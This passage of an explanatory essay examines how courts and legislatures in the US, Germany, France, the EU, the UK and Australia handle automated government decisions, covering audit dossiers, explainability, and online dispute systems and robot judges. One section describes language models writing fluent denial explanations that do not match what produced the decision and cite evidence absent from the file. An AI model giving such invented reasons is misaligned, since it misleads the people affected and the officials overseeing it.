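The remaining dispute is about systems that perform well in tests even though no official can explain how they reach their results. Coglianese gives the example of software that the Department of Veterans Affairs uses to predict which veterans are at high risk of suicide. The software did this better than experienced psychiatrists, so the agency has more expertise than before if expertise means getting the answer right. But if it also means noticing when changed conditions have made the answers wrong,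 the agency still needs people who understand the system's limits, even if the system passed a test three years ago.

### Asking for reasons

In *The Judicial Demand for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, argues that judges should insist on some explanation when they weigh an agency's reasons for a decision that software helped to make. Judges would work out case by case what kind of explanation suits a benefits claimant, a jury or a regulated company. In her view, agencies that expected to be sued would then start buying software that could provide such explanations.

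An agency can explain a computer's decision in several ways. It can choose a model simple enough for people to follow, though such models are often less accurate. It can try to reconstruct how a complex model reached its result. It can describe the model as a whole, including its training data, its goal and its results on new cases, without explaining its inner workings. Or it can explain one person's result, for example by telling Ruiz that the program would have paid her if not for a $2,600 payroll entry from a particular employer in March. Deeks accepts that explanations cost money, may expose trade secrets and can reduce accuracy.

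Explaining individual results would have exposed the worst errors quickly. An amputee who reads that he has no foot problems can spot the mistake, and so can a laid-off welder who reads that he earned $500 a week all quarter. Explanations work less well against errors that show up only across many cases. If a program wrongly denies twice as many claims from one ethnic group as from another, each denial letter may still contain a sensible reason.

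### Caputo's dossier

Caputo, who proposes "deference to audit", thinks courts should mainly ask whether the agency has tested the software properly, rather than ask for its reasons. A court that demands a good explanation will get one, but it will learn only that the agency can explain the software plausibly.

The evidence would be a "Model and System Dossier", which the agency would have to add to the official record of its decision and could not write up after someone sued. Much of it resembles paperwork that the White House budget office already asks agencies for, but a claimant could use gaps in the dossier to challenge a decision in court. For the program in Ruiz's case, it might look like this:

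| Part of the dossier | What the housing agency would record |
|---|---|
| Role | Whether a match stops payments by itself, and how often caseworkers overrule it |
| Data | Where the payroll records come from, and their known gaps |
| Performance | Error rates, overall and for different groups and kinds of case |
| Stress tests | How the program handles awkward inputs such as shared names, and what the agency did about failures |
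| Monitoring | How staff will notice falling accuracy, and at what point they must act |
| Explanations | What staff can reconstruct about a single decision, and how far to trust it |
| Changes | Every update, with the reason for it |
| Responsibility | Which official owns the program and who can approve changes |
| Vendor limits | What the contract lets the agency inspect, and what the vendor keeps secret |

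The amount of detail required would depend on the stakes. Software that recommends denying disability benefits would need much more detailed documentation than software that sorts mail.

### When an update changes the rule

An agency normally has to give notice and invite public comment before it changes a binding rule. Software changes all the time, and requiring the full procedure for every update would bring updates to a halt. But an update can change who gets paid, just as a new regulation can.

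Caputo proposes requiring some procedure when a change is "material". A court would consider whether the update shifts the rate of approvals and denials, changes which facts drive the results, affects some groups differently, or introduces a new kind of model. An agency could set thresholds in advance, such as a rise of two percentage points in denials.

The overall rate isn't enough by itself, because an update can change who loses payments without changing how many people do. Suppose the housing program stops 2,000 people's payments a year both before and after an update, but 600 of those people are now casual workers whom the old version would have paid. Casual workers then face what amounts to a new rule.

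After a material change, the agency would update the dossier, give notice and explain what it expects to happen. Caputo presents this as lighter than ordinary rulemaking. But elsewhere he says that when an update alters the standard the agency applies, the agency has amended its rule and should follow the usual process for amendments. He needs this second claim because the Supreme Court held in 2015 that judges may not add procedures that the Administrative Procedure Act doesn't require. The two claims are hard to reconcile, and the difference matters to an agency because a notice might take a week, whereas Caputo's own example of a slow rulemaking, changing one number in an air-quality standard, took three years.

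The trigger also works only if the agency knows about the change. An agency that rents a language model from a vendor may not learn of an update unless its contract requires the vendor to report it.

### What the court would check

Under deference to audit, a judge would check whether the agency had produced the dossier, measured the software's performance, looked for ways the software could fail, kept up its monitoring and change log, and had an independent body confirm that it met the standards. She would not try to decide whether the software was correct. If the agency had done all this, she would presume that the technical parts of the decision were reasonable. Otherwise, she would review the decision more skeptically.

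A claimant could rebut the presumption by pointing to a specific fault, such as a bias that the agency's tests had missed, and she could use the dossier to look for one. She could not win merely by saying that computers are untrustworthy. Congress and the courts would keep the final say over what an audit must include, but could leave the details to an office such as the White House budget office.

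This approach is attractive after *Loper Bright* because the agency would show judges test results instead of asking them to trust its expertise. Arkansas, Michigan and Idaho would all have failed, and a judge could have seen this without understanding the code. Agencies would also have a reason to run tests that they now have a strong incentive to skip.

Australia's Robodebt scheme is a harder case. An audit would have exposed the problem if it had compared averaged incomes with real pay slips, but not if it had only checked the computer's arithmetic. A court should decide whether an average can prove a debt without deferring to an audit, because that is a question of law.

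### A claimant the audit expected

Suppose the housing agency does all of this well. Its program stops 2,000 people's payments in a year, and independent auditors find that 1% of those decisions are wrong. The standard allows 2%, so the program passes, even though Ruiz is one of the 20 people whose payments it wrongly stopped.

The audit is perfectly accurate, and it predicted that 20 people would be in her position. If the court treats the audit pass as a reason to believe her match is correct, all 20 will face a presumption based on a test that counted their matches as errors.

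The dossier can help Ruiz if it is detailed enough. Suppose 40 of the 2,000 share a name with someone else in the payroll records, and 16 of the 20 errors fall among those 40. For someone with a shared name, the chance of a wrong match is 16 in 40, or 40%. For everyone else it is 4 in 1,960, or about 0.2%. A hearing judge who knows this should treat Ruiz's match as weak evidence, and her notebook could easily decide the case in her favor, whereas a judge who has only the overall error rate of 1% will think she is almost certainly lying.

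Agencies won't always know which breakdown matters. Caputo asks for separate results for different populations and case types, but an agency could report results by age, sex, race and region without thinking to check names. The other four errors may have nothing in common. In one, perhaps an employer typed $2,600 instead of $1,600. No audit would pick out that case, but a letter that named the employer and the month would let the claimant spot the mistake.

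The scope of the presumption therefore matters. Caputo limits it to the "technical components" of a decision. On a sensible reading, the court could accept that matching payroll records is a reasonable way to look for undeclared income and still require the agency to prove that this record belongs to this woman. But in Ruiz's case the program itself produced the claim that the record is hers, and an agency's lawyer would certainly call that claim a technical component. A rule based on Caputo's proposal should state that an audit supports the choice of a system, and that in a single case it deserves no more weight than the measured error rate in cases of that kind justifies.

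Even if a program has tested well, a person affected by its decision would still need a hearing and a real explanation. The Houston teachers won because they couldn't check their own scores, and a favorable audit of the program would not have changed that. The Idaho judge was probably right to ask for both testing and appeals, since each catches errors that the other misses.

### Who audits the auditors?

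A judge who can't evaluate software would also have trouble evaluating an audit of it. Caputo concedes that courts could confirm the documents exist but not that they are accurate. He proposes several layers of auditors. Each agency would have an internal unit, which would know the system well but might share the blind spots of the people who built it. The Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, and the agencies' inspectors general would check from outside. A central office would examine the systems with the greatest effect on people's lives.

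Most of these auditors would work for the president, who also runs the agencies they would audit. President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general in January 2025, and in June 2026 the Supreme Court ended the long-standing protection that kept presidents from freely removing the heads of independent agencies. An auditor's findings deserve less weight if she can lose her job for an unwelcome one. A court can ask who chose the auditor and who can dismiss her without any technical knowledge.

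A court can also compare the audit with what happened afterward. If the auditors expected 20 wrongful stops a year and judges overturn 150 at hearings, something is wrong with the audit. A low number of overturned decisions would be only weak evidence that the audit was right, because many people never appeal.

Agencies' limited capacity is a more immediate problem. Brookings found gaps in their safeguard information, so they would rarely earn the presumption if courts adopted Caputo's test now. That might push them to improve, or they might just hire consultants to produce the paperwork. Caputo's plan depends on audits becoming cheaper relative to the systems they cover, which he expects because one test can serve millions of decisions. He says he would be wrong if auditing costs rose as fast as the software's complexity, because the dossier would then add to the paperwork that he blames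 for slowing government.

### Secret methods

When lawyers for disabled people in Idaho asked why their clients' budgets had fallen, the agency replied that the formula was a trade secret, although the state had developed it itself. Vendors have a better claim to secrecy because a competitor could copy what they disclose.

Caputo would make the agency state in the dossier what it is withholding and why. A court could then order the vendor to show the material to the judge and the challenger's experts, who would have to keep it confidential. If a system is so secret that nobody can evaluate it, he would not let it decide people's rights. He also wants agencies to write inspection rights into their contracts, since these are much easier to get before they buy the software than after.

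Confidential disclosure suits a class action. De Liban's side spent hundreds of hours and thousands of dollars on the Arkansas case, and with a court order he could have had an expert go through everything. Ruiz has no lawyer or expert, and no one will give her the source code at a benefits hearing. She has to rely on someone independent having already seen the secret parts. The simplest rule would deny the presumption to any part of a system that the auditors could not inspect, so that the agency and its vendor, rather than the claimant, would bear the consequences of the secrecy.

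The Houston judge dealt with the conflict differently. He let the vendor keep its secrets but held that the district could not dismiss teachers based on them.

### Invented explanations

A language model can write a fluent explanation of why it denied a claim, but the explanation may have little to do with what produced the denial and may cite evidence that isn't in the file. This is a serious problem for anyone relying on the stated reasons, and one of Caputo's grounds for preferring audits.

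He would require each explanation to point to particular documents, and have someone check that the documents exist and support it. The agency should also test the explanation against the system's behavior in similar cases. If the letter to Ruiz gives the payroll entry as the reason she lost her benefit, staff can remove the entry and rerun the case. If the program still denies her, the letter was wrong. A single rerun won't catch everything, because two facts may each have been enough for a denial, but it takes almost no effort, and staff can't rerun a caseworker's decision this way.

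Caputo's best reply to people who think invented reasons should disqualify a computer's decision is the comparison with human officials. Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people often can't report what influenced their own judgments, and an official who writes a denial letter may sincerely give reasons that played no part in the decision. Courts have long tolerated this. Caputo hopes researchers will eventually learn to read a model's reasoning from its internal activity, though he grants that current methods give only limited insight into large models.

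The reply works if agencies actually run the tests. A caseworker who invents reasons gives them only to the few hundred people whose files she handles, but an untested model could give invented, better-written reasons to everyone whose case the agency decides.

### After the court finds a fault

A court that finds an agency's decision unlawful can set it aside, or it can leave the decision in force while the agency fixes the problem. Caputo leans toward leaving decisions in force when software decides claims in bulk. Setting aside every decision a system has made could return millions of cases to an agency that no longer has the staff to redo them, including many that the fault didn't affect. He makes an exception for software that has systematically denied benefits to people who qualify.

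The exception should probably be wide. Robodebt's averages could not prove a debt against anyone, so no case deserved to stand while officials looked into it. MiDAS was right in about a third of its fraud findings, which gives some support to rechecking them one at a time, but Michigan took until August 2017 to finish. Under a compromise settlement, the agency agreed to review every finding and to stop collecting money from the accused in the meantime. By then some of them had gone bankrupt or lost their homes, which a refund does not undo. A judge who sees good evidence of a fault like this has reason to stop collections before the audit is done.

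## Which decisions may a government hand to a computer?

A legislature has to settle whether an agency may delegate a decision to software before a court can ask how well the agency used that software. Delegating a decision means handing it to another person or to a system while remaining legally responsible for it.

Two examples help to compare the laws. In the first, a city charges €30 when a car is parked for longer than the driver paid for. A camera reads the license plate, a program compares it with the payment record, and the notice goes out without any official seeing it. In the second, a program reads a man's medical reports and refuses him a disability benefit because it concludes that he can still do desk work.

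### Germany's no-discretion rule

Since 2017, section 35a of Germany's administrative procedure act has allowed a fully automated decision only if a legal provision permits it and the decision involves neither discretion (*Ermessen*) nor a margin of judgment (*Beurteilungsspielraum*). A margin of judgment is leeway in applying a vague standard, which courts largely leave to the official, as when an examiner grades an essay (section 35a as reprinted in Lexmea, *VwVfG Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*).

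The parking penalty involves neither, so the city would need only a law that permits automation. (Real German parking fines come under a separate law on minor offenses, which lets officials drop a case, so section 35a is only a yardstick here.)

The disability refusal is a harder case. Deciding whether a man with back pain and depression can hold a desk job takes a lot of judgment, but German law gives the agency no choice about the result. If he meets the statutory definition, he is entitled to the money, and a court will decide for itself whether he meets it. A test based only on discretion could therefore let a computer refuse him. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer (2026), in *Germany*, a survey of the country's law on automated decisions, report that some scholars would also keep software from applying standards it can't handle, such as "prevailing public interest". They add that the section's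 legislative history doesn't support this reading.

Social benefits come under a parallel provision with looser wording, which allows full automation if there is "no reason for the individual case to be handled by public officials". A disputed medical report seems a good reason, but the agency has to notice the dispute. German law helps somewhat by requiring the agency to consider relevant facts the claimant supplies, even if the automated process would miss them. Ana Ruiz's notebook would be an example. The tax code takes a more practical approach by letting taxpayers fill in a special section of the return to have an official look at it. Officials also check a random sample of returns and any that a risk program flags.

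Outside tax, agencies have hardly used these powers. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer found only a few examples, mainly vehicle registration and notices for the fee that funds public broadcasting. The broadcasting provision, Gesetze Bayern's *§ 10a Vollständig automatisierter Erlass von Bescheiden*, also allows full automation only where there is no discretion.

An agency that ignores section 35a doesn't risk much. According to Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer, scholars think that the resulting decision would usually be unlawful but not void, and that a court might disregard the breach as a mere error of form. But the decision may be void if the computer exercised discretion.

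Section 35a's requirement that automated decisions involve no discretion also limits how much courts defer to software. German courts decide afresh whether an agency applied a binding rule correctly, but they check a discretionary choice only for legal errors, such as ignoring a relevant fact. The requirement therefore confines software mostly to decisions that a judge can fully redo. This is a better defense of the requirement than the usual argument that computers can't exercise judgment, because it doesn't depend on how good the computers are.

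### Bavaria drops the condition

On December 2, 2026, Bavaria's parliament debated how far state agencies may rely on AI, as Antenne Bayern's *Was darf KI?* reported, and passed a law that lets AI make discretionary decisions. The law applies in principle to every kind of administrative procedure. Florian Herrmann, the minister who runs the state chancellery, said the most sensible places to start were grants, public contracts, market licenses and simple building permits, according to the Bayerische Staatszeitung.

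Bavaria had already taken a different approach in a 2022 act, reprinted in Gesetze Bayern's *BayDiG*, which does not bar automated decisions that involve discretion. The act requires agencies to check their automated systems regularly for suitability, objectivity and cost-effectiveness, and to provide controls and legal protection whenever they use AI. A more cautious draft in neighbouring Baden-Württemberg, published on the state's consultation site, Beteiligungsportal Baden-Württemberg (2025), would allow automated decisions only where there is no discretion.

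Johannes Becher of the Greens called the new Bavarian law a "blank check for AI" and said that people should decide when a case calls for experience and a delicate touch. Horst Arnold, a Social Democrat, predicted a flood of lawsuits that would merely move the bureaucracy into the courts. Herrmann replied that officials aren't infallible either and that courts overturn their decisions too.

Herrmann's comparison is the right one, but it needs data that lawsuits may not supply. Suppose 100 firms apply for 20 grants and software ranks them. The law still lets the firm in 21st place sue. But unless judges change their approach, they will look only for legal errors in the ranking, as they would if an official had drawn it up. A single ranking won't show whether the software tends to favor applications written in fluent bureaucratic language. Judges could reasonably ask for test results from many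 applications before they treat the software's ranking as leniently as an official's.

The federal rule may change too. In its reform program, the *Modernisierungsagenda für Staat und Verwaltung (Bund)* (2025), the federal government promises to amend the procedure act to make AI easier to use, including by adding a legal basis for fully automated decisions. According to its *Erster Fortschrittsbericht zur Föderalen Modernisierungsagenda* (2026), the government aims to put a bill to amend the act before the cabinet in the last quarter of 2026. A bill that supplied only the general legal basis would help agencies with vehicle registrations and fee notices, but it would not let them follow Bavaria.

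### France and software that rewrites its own rules

In June 2018 France's Constitutional Council upheld a law that let agencies automate individual decisions, but with conditions based on the kind of software instead of the kind of decision. An agency may not rely solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules unless the agency controls and validates the changes. The agency must also understand the algorithm well enough to explain to the person affected, in detail and intelligibly, how it handled their case.

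The Council noted several other safeguards in the law. The agency must state in the notice that an algorithm produced the decision. If it can't disclose how the algorithm works without revealing a protected secret, it can't rely on the algorithm alone. If someone asks the agency to reconsider, it can't base the new decision solely on software. Nor can it fully automate decisions that use sensitive data, such as health data.

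The city could easily meet these conditions for a parking penalty. The disability agency could not, because its program reads medical reports.

The ban on self-revising algorithms doesn't cover most machine-learning systems, because they learn before an agency installs them and then stay fixed until the next update. A fixed model doesn't revise its own rules, even if nobody knows exactly what those rules are. The ban matters mainly when a vendor sends an update, since the agency then has to validate the new version before relying on it. For a large language model, the duty to explain how it handled a particular case is a more serious obstacle than the ban.

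### When has the computer made the decision?

Rules on automated decisions apply only if the computer made the decision, and an agency can often avoid them by having a person sign the decision. Article 22 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. The article makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent, and decisions that a law authorizes with suitable safeguards.

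Article 22 covers even a €30 penalty because the penalty has legal effects, so the city needs a law that authorizes automation. The disability agency uses health data, so it must also either get the man's explicit consent or rely on a law that serves a substantial public interest and protects his rights.

A refusal may count as an automated decision even if a caseworker signs it. The EU's Court of Justice dealt with a similar problem in 2023 in a case about Schufa, a German company that rates people's creditworthiness. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score. Schufa argued that it had only calculated a number and that the lender had made the decision. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant might have got no explanation of the score, because the lender couldn't give one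 and Schufa wouldn't have had to.

The ruling concerned private companies, but its reasoning could also apply to any agency whose caseworkers routinely approve what the program recommends. The ruling is also much stricter than the US "principal basis" test for high-impact AI.

Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer report one commentator's criticism that the ruling may weaken protection. A court can check whether a person took part, but how strongly the person relied on a score is vaguer and may be difficult to prove.

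An agency can measure how much a program's recommendation affects its officials' decisions by hiding the recommendation in a random share of cases, as researchers did in Dane County. A claimant can't run that experiment, so a court that wants to apply the Schufa ruling to agencies should expect them to produce the figures.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 as a list of permitted automated decisions. The proposal would also make clear that a company may automate a decision needed for a contract even if a person could have made it. This would matter little for either example, because governments mostly rely on the exception for decisions that a law authorizes.

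Britain has gone further in allowing automated decisions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the UK's version of Article 22 with new rules that took effect in February 2026. Under these rules, a decision is automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, and ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful. Organizations may now make most such decisions even if none of the old exceptions applies, but they must tell the person affected about the decision and let her comment on it, contest it and have a human intervene.

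The city could therefore automate its parking penalties, where an error costs €30, without a special law. Britain's change helps the disability agency much less, because the stricter conditions still apply to decisions based on health data. The agency would need either explicit consent or both a legal basis for the decision and a substantial public interest in using the data. The Social Security Act 1998 already provides part of that basis, since it lets a computer make benefit decisions as long as an official is responsible for its operation.

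### A decision that nobody made

An Australian taxpayer named Pintarich lost a good deal of money in a dispute over who had made a decision. In 2014 a tax official typed some details into a template, and a computer produced a letter offering to accept a lump sum of about A$839,000, including interest. Pintarich paid. The tax office later said that the letter was a mistake and that he still owed interest.

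In 2018 two of the three Federal Court judges who heard his appeal agreed with the tax office. They held that a decision requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and some outward expression of it. The official had never made up his mind to waive the interest, so the letter wasn't a decision.

Justice Duncan Kerr dissented. He wrote that the legal concept of a decision "cannot be static", because technology now allows decisions without any human mental process. He also thought it would undermine administrative law if officials could issue something that looked like a decision and then disown it because of what had or hadn't gone through their minds.

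Kerr has the better argument. The majority's rule lets an agency escape the consequences of its computer's mistakes, but not a citizen who relied on the computer. It could also leave people with no decision to challenge. The man refused a disability benefit by software might be told that nobody had decided anything about him. The driver might refuse to pay his parking penalty because nobody had decided to impose it.

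German scholars have had much the same argument. Some objected that an automated act expresses nobody's intention. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer point out that German law already recognizes permits that nobody intended, which come into existence because an agency failed to answer in time.

Australia has mostly avoided the problem through statutes that treat a computer's output as an official's decision. Its social security law does this, so the disability refusal would count as a decision there. The royal commission on Robodebt called for a general legal framework for automated decisions, and the Attorney-General's Department consulted on one in late 2024. From December 10, 2026, federal agencies and many companies must disclose in their privacy policies what kinds of significant decisions their programs make or substantially help to make. This requirement will help people find out about automated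 decisions, but it doesn't overturn the Pintarich ruling.

### Stakes and explanations in EU law

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, sorts AI systems by their use. Its list of high-risk uses includes deciding who is eligible for "essential public assistance benefits and services", which covers the disability program but not the parking penalty. A program that merely applies fixed rules people wrote probably isn't AI under the Act anyway.

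Agencies may use high-risk systems, subject to human oversight. The provider has to design the system so that people can oversee it, and the agency has to assign that work to someone with the competence and authority to do it. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard its output and stop it, but may still miss many errors. A listed system can be exempt from the high-risk label if it doesn't materially influence decisions, for example because it only sorts incoming documents. But a listed system is always high-risk if it profiles people, which includes evaluating their health or finances.

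These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on July 27, 2026, postponed them to December 2, 2027, for listed uses such as benefits, and to August 2, 2028, for AI built into regulated products ("EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force", The National Law Review, July 2026). The original Act also gave public authorities until August 2030 to fix systems they already had. A disability claimant may therefore wait years for the protection.

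The Act also gives people harmed by a decision a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the part a high-risk system played in it and of the decision's main elements. This right is in a different chapter from the postponed duties, but it applies only if the system counts as high-risk, so a claimant would probably have trouble using it before December 2027.

The GDPR entitles a person subject to a fully automated decision to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice explained what this means in February 2025, after a phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The Court held that the customer was entitled to know which of her data the credit company had used and how it had used them to reach the result. Sending her a complicated formula wouldn't be enough. It might be enough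 to tell her how the result would have changed if her data had been different.

The credit company also claimed trade secret protection. The Court held that a company that does so must give the disputed material to a court or regulator, which weighs the secret against the person's right to an explanation. A government contractor that builds a disability program would face the same procedure. This is much better for the claimant than what happened in Idaho, where the agency just said the formula was secret.

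The parking penalty is easy to explain well. The notice can give the plate, the time and the missing payment, and the driver can produce a receipt. For the disability refusal, the agency might say that the program would have approved the claim if one doctor had described the man's back pain as severe. He could then ask that doctor for a fuller report. But he might instead learn only that the result depended on many small features of a 60-page file, which wouldn't help him even though it is true.

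### Tests that point in different directions

These laws draw on a common set of considerations, though none of them uses all of the tests in the same way.

| Test | Where it matters most | Parking penalty | Disability refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a rule fix the result? | Germany | Yes | In law yes, but applying it takes judgment |
| How much is at stake? | AI Act | €30 | Possibly the man's whole income |
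| Can someone undo the harm? | None of them directly | A refund repairs nearly all of it | Back pay may arrive after an eviction |
| Can the agency explain the result? | France, GDPR | Easily | Only in part |
| Can the person reach a human? | France, GDPR, UK | Useful if the record is wrong | Essential if the file is incomplete |

The parking penalty is a good candidate for automation under every test. The tests conflict over cases like the disability refusal, and over the grants and permits that Bavaria is considering automating. An agency that followed only the German test would let software refuse a disability benefit, because the decision involves no discretion, even though losing the benefit can ruin someone. The same agency would need a person to decide on a small grant for a village festival, which is discretionary but rarely ruins anyone who loses it.

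Better software makes this mismatch worse. Legislators wrote the German test when most official software followed fixed instructions, so whether a decision involved discretion was a fair guide to whether software could make it. Current language models can apply open-ended standards. In Posner and Saran's accident experiment, GPT-5 always gave the expected answer under the "most significant relationship" test. That doesn't prove that a model would choose well among festival grants, where there is no expected answer. But a ban on automating discretionary decisions can no longer rest on the claim that software can apply only mechanical rules.

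The test also gives legislatures a bad incentive. If computers may decide only where there is no discretion, a government that wants to automate can remove the discretion from the statute. Germany's federal reform program says that new laws should allow automation and names "Law as Code" as a possible key to this. Removing discretion is sensible for vehicle registration, but Arkansas's experience with home care shows the harm that can follow when fixed categories replace a nurse's judgment.

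None of the laws gives much weight to whether the harm is reversible. They mostly let people contest the decision afterward, which is fine for the driver. The US Supreme Court has paid more attention to timing. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), it held that welfare recipients must get a hearing before the government stops their payments, because a person with no other income can't wait for a correction. In *Mathews v. Eldridge*, it held that a hearing afterward was enough for disability benefits, partly because those recipients weren't necessarily poor. That assumption is open to doubt, but either way a government should consider what happens to the person while the appeal is pending.

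A simple way to respect this difference is to let software approve claims but not refuse them. Suppose the disability agency gets 10,000 claims and a caseworker needs an hour and a half for each. With 500 caseworker hours a week, the agency takes 30 weeks to decide them all. If software approves the 6,000 clearest claims, the caseworkers can finish the other 4,000 in 12 weeks, and a person still reads every file before a claim is refused.

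Some countries already pay benefits in a similar way. Austria pays family allowance without an application in some cases, and an explanatory text from the Austrian parliament describes a plan to create a general legal basis for fully automated procedures.

When software approves the clear claims and caseworkers decide the rest, the agency loses money if the software approves people who don't qualify. Those people seldom complain, so the agency has to check a sample of approvals itself. Caseworkers who know that the software has already approved the clear claims may also start to read every remaining file as a likely refusal. To counter this, the agency could mix in some files that the software would have approved, though claimants would wait a little longer.

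The laws also differ in what they mean by access to a person. That person might decide the case from the start, as the German sister provision requires when there is a reason for it, or reconsider it on request, as in Britain. She might also only listen and explain, with no power to change the result. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer report that Bavaria requires agencies that fully automate a procedure to offer advice and hearings by non-digital means. A patient official on the phone could help the disabled man a lot by finding out that his file is missing a report, but if she can't reopen the case, he would be better off with a less sympathetic official who can.

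### What a government should keep for itself

A government could let software help write rules as well as apply them to individual people. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (Caputo, 2025), an earlier paper by the law professor who proposed deference to audit, asks when people should let AI systems make decisions about governing AI. Caputo compares this to Congress delegating power to expert agencies. In both cases, whoever delegates the power knows less than whoever receives it and can't be sure they have the same goals.

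The paper recommends delegating for specific and limited purposes, under instructions clear enough to serve as the "intelligible principle" that Congress must give an agency. On questions of great importance, American courts require Congress to say very plainly that it is delegating the decision. Caputo suggests that it may be best not to delegate some matters, or to delegate them to AI only with substantial human instruction and oversight. His examples are the thresholds at which AI risks count as critical and the rules for autonomous weapons.

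For other matters he would separate the technical work from the final choice. An AI system could research and propose a threshold at which a company should run a full safety evaluation, and an accountable person would accept or reject it. A system could also decide how to divide the effort of testing AI models for dangerous behavior, with a person approving any large shift. The system would have to give its real reasons, and members of the public affected by a rule would have a chance to comment before the system settled it.

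American constitutional law is a weak model for limiting what a government may delegate to a computer. Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, but the Supreme Court has struck down federal statutes for lacking one only in 1935, and it has accepted instructions as loose as regulating in the "public interest". In June 2025 it again declined to make the test stricter. A government that borrowed only this test could delegate almost anything. Administrative law is a better model, because its requirements that agencies give reasons and take public comment limit them more than the constitutional test does.

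Caputo's division between technical work and final choice also applies to disability benefits, with one complication. Parliament should decide who counts as disabled, and software might then apply the definition. But a program that reads medical reports usually produces a probability, and somebody has to choose how high it must be before the agency pays. Suppose 1,000 people apply and the program gives 300 of them a chance of between 50% and 60% of qualifying. Raising the cutoff from 50% to 60% would exclude all 300 without any change to the statute.

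By Caputo's reasoning an accountable official should make that choice, not a vendor's engineer who thinks of it as tuning.

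## Is it legitimate to resolve a dispute with no human decider?

Online marketplaces, like governments, hand decisions to software. They have used it for more than twenty years to settle disputes between users, usually over a single purchase.

### Sixty million disputes a year

eBay hired Colin Rule in 2003 to build the best-known of these systems. Rule (2017), in *Designing a Global Online Dispute Resolution System*, reports that about 1% of purchases led to a problem. That produced more than 60 million disputes a year, over $100 on average. A staff of 1,000 mediators would each have had to settle about 240 of them every working day. Software resolved about 90% without any help from eBay's staff. (The figures come from people who worked for eBay, and Riikka Koulu, in a 2018 book from Taylor & Francis, treats the 60 million as a claim.)

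The software seldom had to judge who was right, though. Suppose a bidder won a $100 lamp and didn't pay. *eBay's De Facto Low Value High Volume Resolution Process* (Del Duca, Rule and Rimpfel, 2014) describes how eBay handled such cases. When the seller reported the problem, the software asked the bidder to pay, prove she had already paid, or request a cancellation. If the seller still wasn't satisfied, he could give her a "strike" on his own authority. A bidder with too many strikes in a short period lost her account. If she appealed her first strike, the software removed it automatically, but eBay didn't tell her that it did this for everyone. Staff read only appeals against later strikes, and 98% of appeals were against a first strike.

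When a buyer complained that an item was missing or faulty, eBay's website first helped the buyer and seller negotiate. If they couldn't agree, a member of eBay's staff decided, normally within 48 hours. ChannelX's *Computers rule on some eBay UK disputes* (2015) reports eBay's confirmation that algorithms were by then deciding some cases that met specific criteria. Software can easily decide a case in which the seller can't provide a tracking number for the parcel.

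Buyers have good reasons to put up with this. The sums are small, the process is free, and a buyer who wins gets back the price and the original shipping. She can still sue for any further loss. Del Duca and colleagues give the example of a phone whose faulty battery burns down the buyer's house. eBay would refund the phone, and the buyer could go to court over the damage to the house.

Sellers have more at stake, since a professional seller can lose their livelihood if eBay suspends their account. Rule admits that users rarely saw eBay as impartial, because it also set their fees and decided which listings to promote.

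eBay's control over payments probably mattered as much as its software. The EU opened a public website in 2016 for complaints against online traders, but it could only pass them on to national dispute bodies. Koulu counted about 46,000 complaints in a market of 500 million consumers. The EU closed the site in July 2025.

### British Columbia keeps its adjudicators

The Civil Resolution Tribunal in British Columbia has used similar software since 2016, but people still make its decisions. It handles small claims of up to C$5,000 and disputes between condominium owners, among others. A website asks the claimant questions, explains the law that seems to apply and offers template letters. The parties can then negotiate online, and a staff member tries to help them agree. If they can't, a tribunal member reads their submissions and issues a decision that a court can enforce.

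This difference from eBay makes sense because the tribunal has public power over people who never chose it. An eBay seller can at least move to another website, but a claimant usually has to bring a small claim to the tribunal instead of going to court, and someone who ignores the claim can lose by default.

### The Estonian robot judge

Articles about AI judges often say that Estonia has one or is building one. The story began with a Wired article on March 25, 2019. The World Economic Forum's *Estonia is building a 'robot judge' to help clear a legal backlog* (2019) repeated that the justice ministry had asked the country's chief data officer, Ott Velsberg, to design a robot judge for small claims, with human judges able to revise its decisions.

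In *Estonia does not develop AI Judge* (2022), a spokeswoman for the Estonian Ministry of Justice called the Wired article about an Estonian AI judge misleading and wrote that there had been no such project "or even an ambition" in the country's public sector. Months later, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia's *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022) still reported that Estonia was piloting AI adjudication of claims below €7,000. The law firm Ellex confirms in *Robot judge* that no AI judges are in use in Estonia.

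The ministry did plan to automate orders for payment, a procedure for collecting debts that nobody disputes. Estonian courts received 45,566 applications for these orders in 2020, compared with 33,658 other civil cases, according to the law firm NJORD. If the debtor objects, the creditor has to pursue the claim as an ordinary lawsuit, so the software would finish only the cases in which the debtor had not objected. That is a much safer task than judging, provided that the debtor received the notice, but many of the people Michigan accused of unemployment fraud never saw theirs.

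### Judging the opinion instead of the judge

In *Chief Justice Robots*, UCLA law professor Eugene Volokh makes the best-known case for robot judges. He argues that people should assess a judge by the quality of the opinions, whatever process produced them. If software can write a persuasive brief for either side, it can also write an opinion for each possible result and choose the more persuasive one.

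He would test it by having the software and about ten average human judges write opinions in the same ten cases. A panel of experts would then rate the opinions without knowing who wrote them. He calls this the Modified John Henry Test, after the railroad worker in the folk song who raced a steam drill. The software would only have to match the human average, because most litigants get an average judge.

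Volokh would give software more responsibility gradually, as a law firm does with its associates. It would begin by translating testimony and drafting opinions for judges. If judges kept adopting the drafts, courts could let the software decide by itself. He accepts that this would probably require constitutional amendments, that finding facts needs a different test, and that hackers and exploitable glitches are a serious danger.

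Ten cases are too few, because a program that fails a quarter of the time would still have about a 6% chance of getting through them without a failure. To be fairly confident that the program fails less than 1% of the time, the panel would need to read about 300 opinions and find nothing wrong.

A bigger difficulty is that an opinion can persuade by leaving out the evidence against it. To notice the omission, experts would need the full record, and preferably the losing side's reply.

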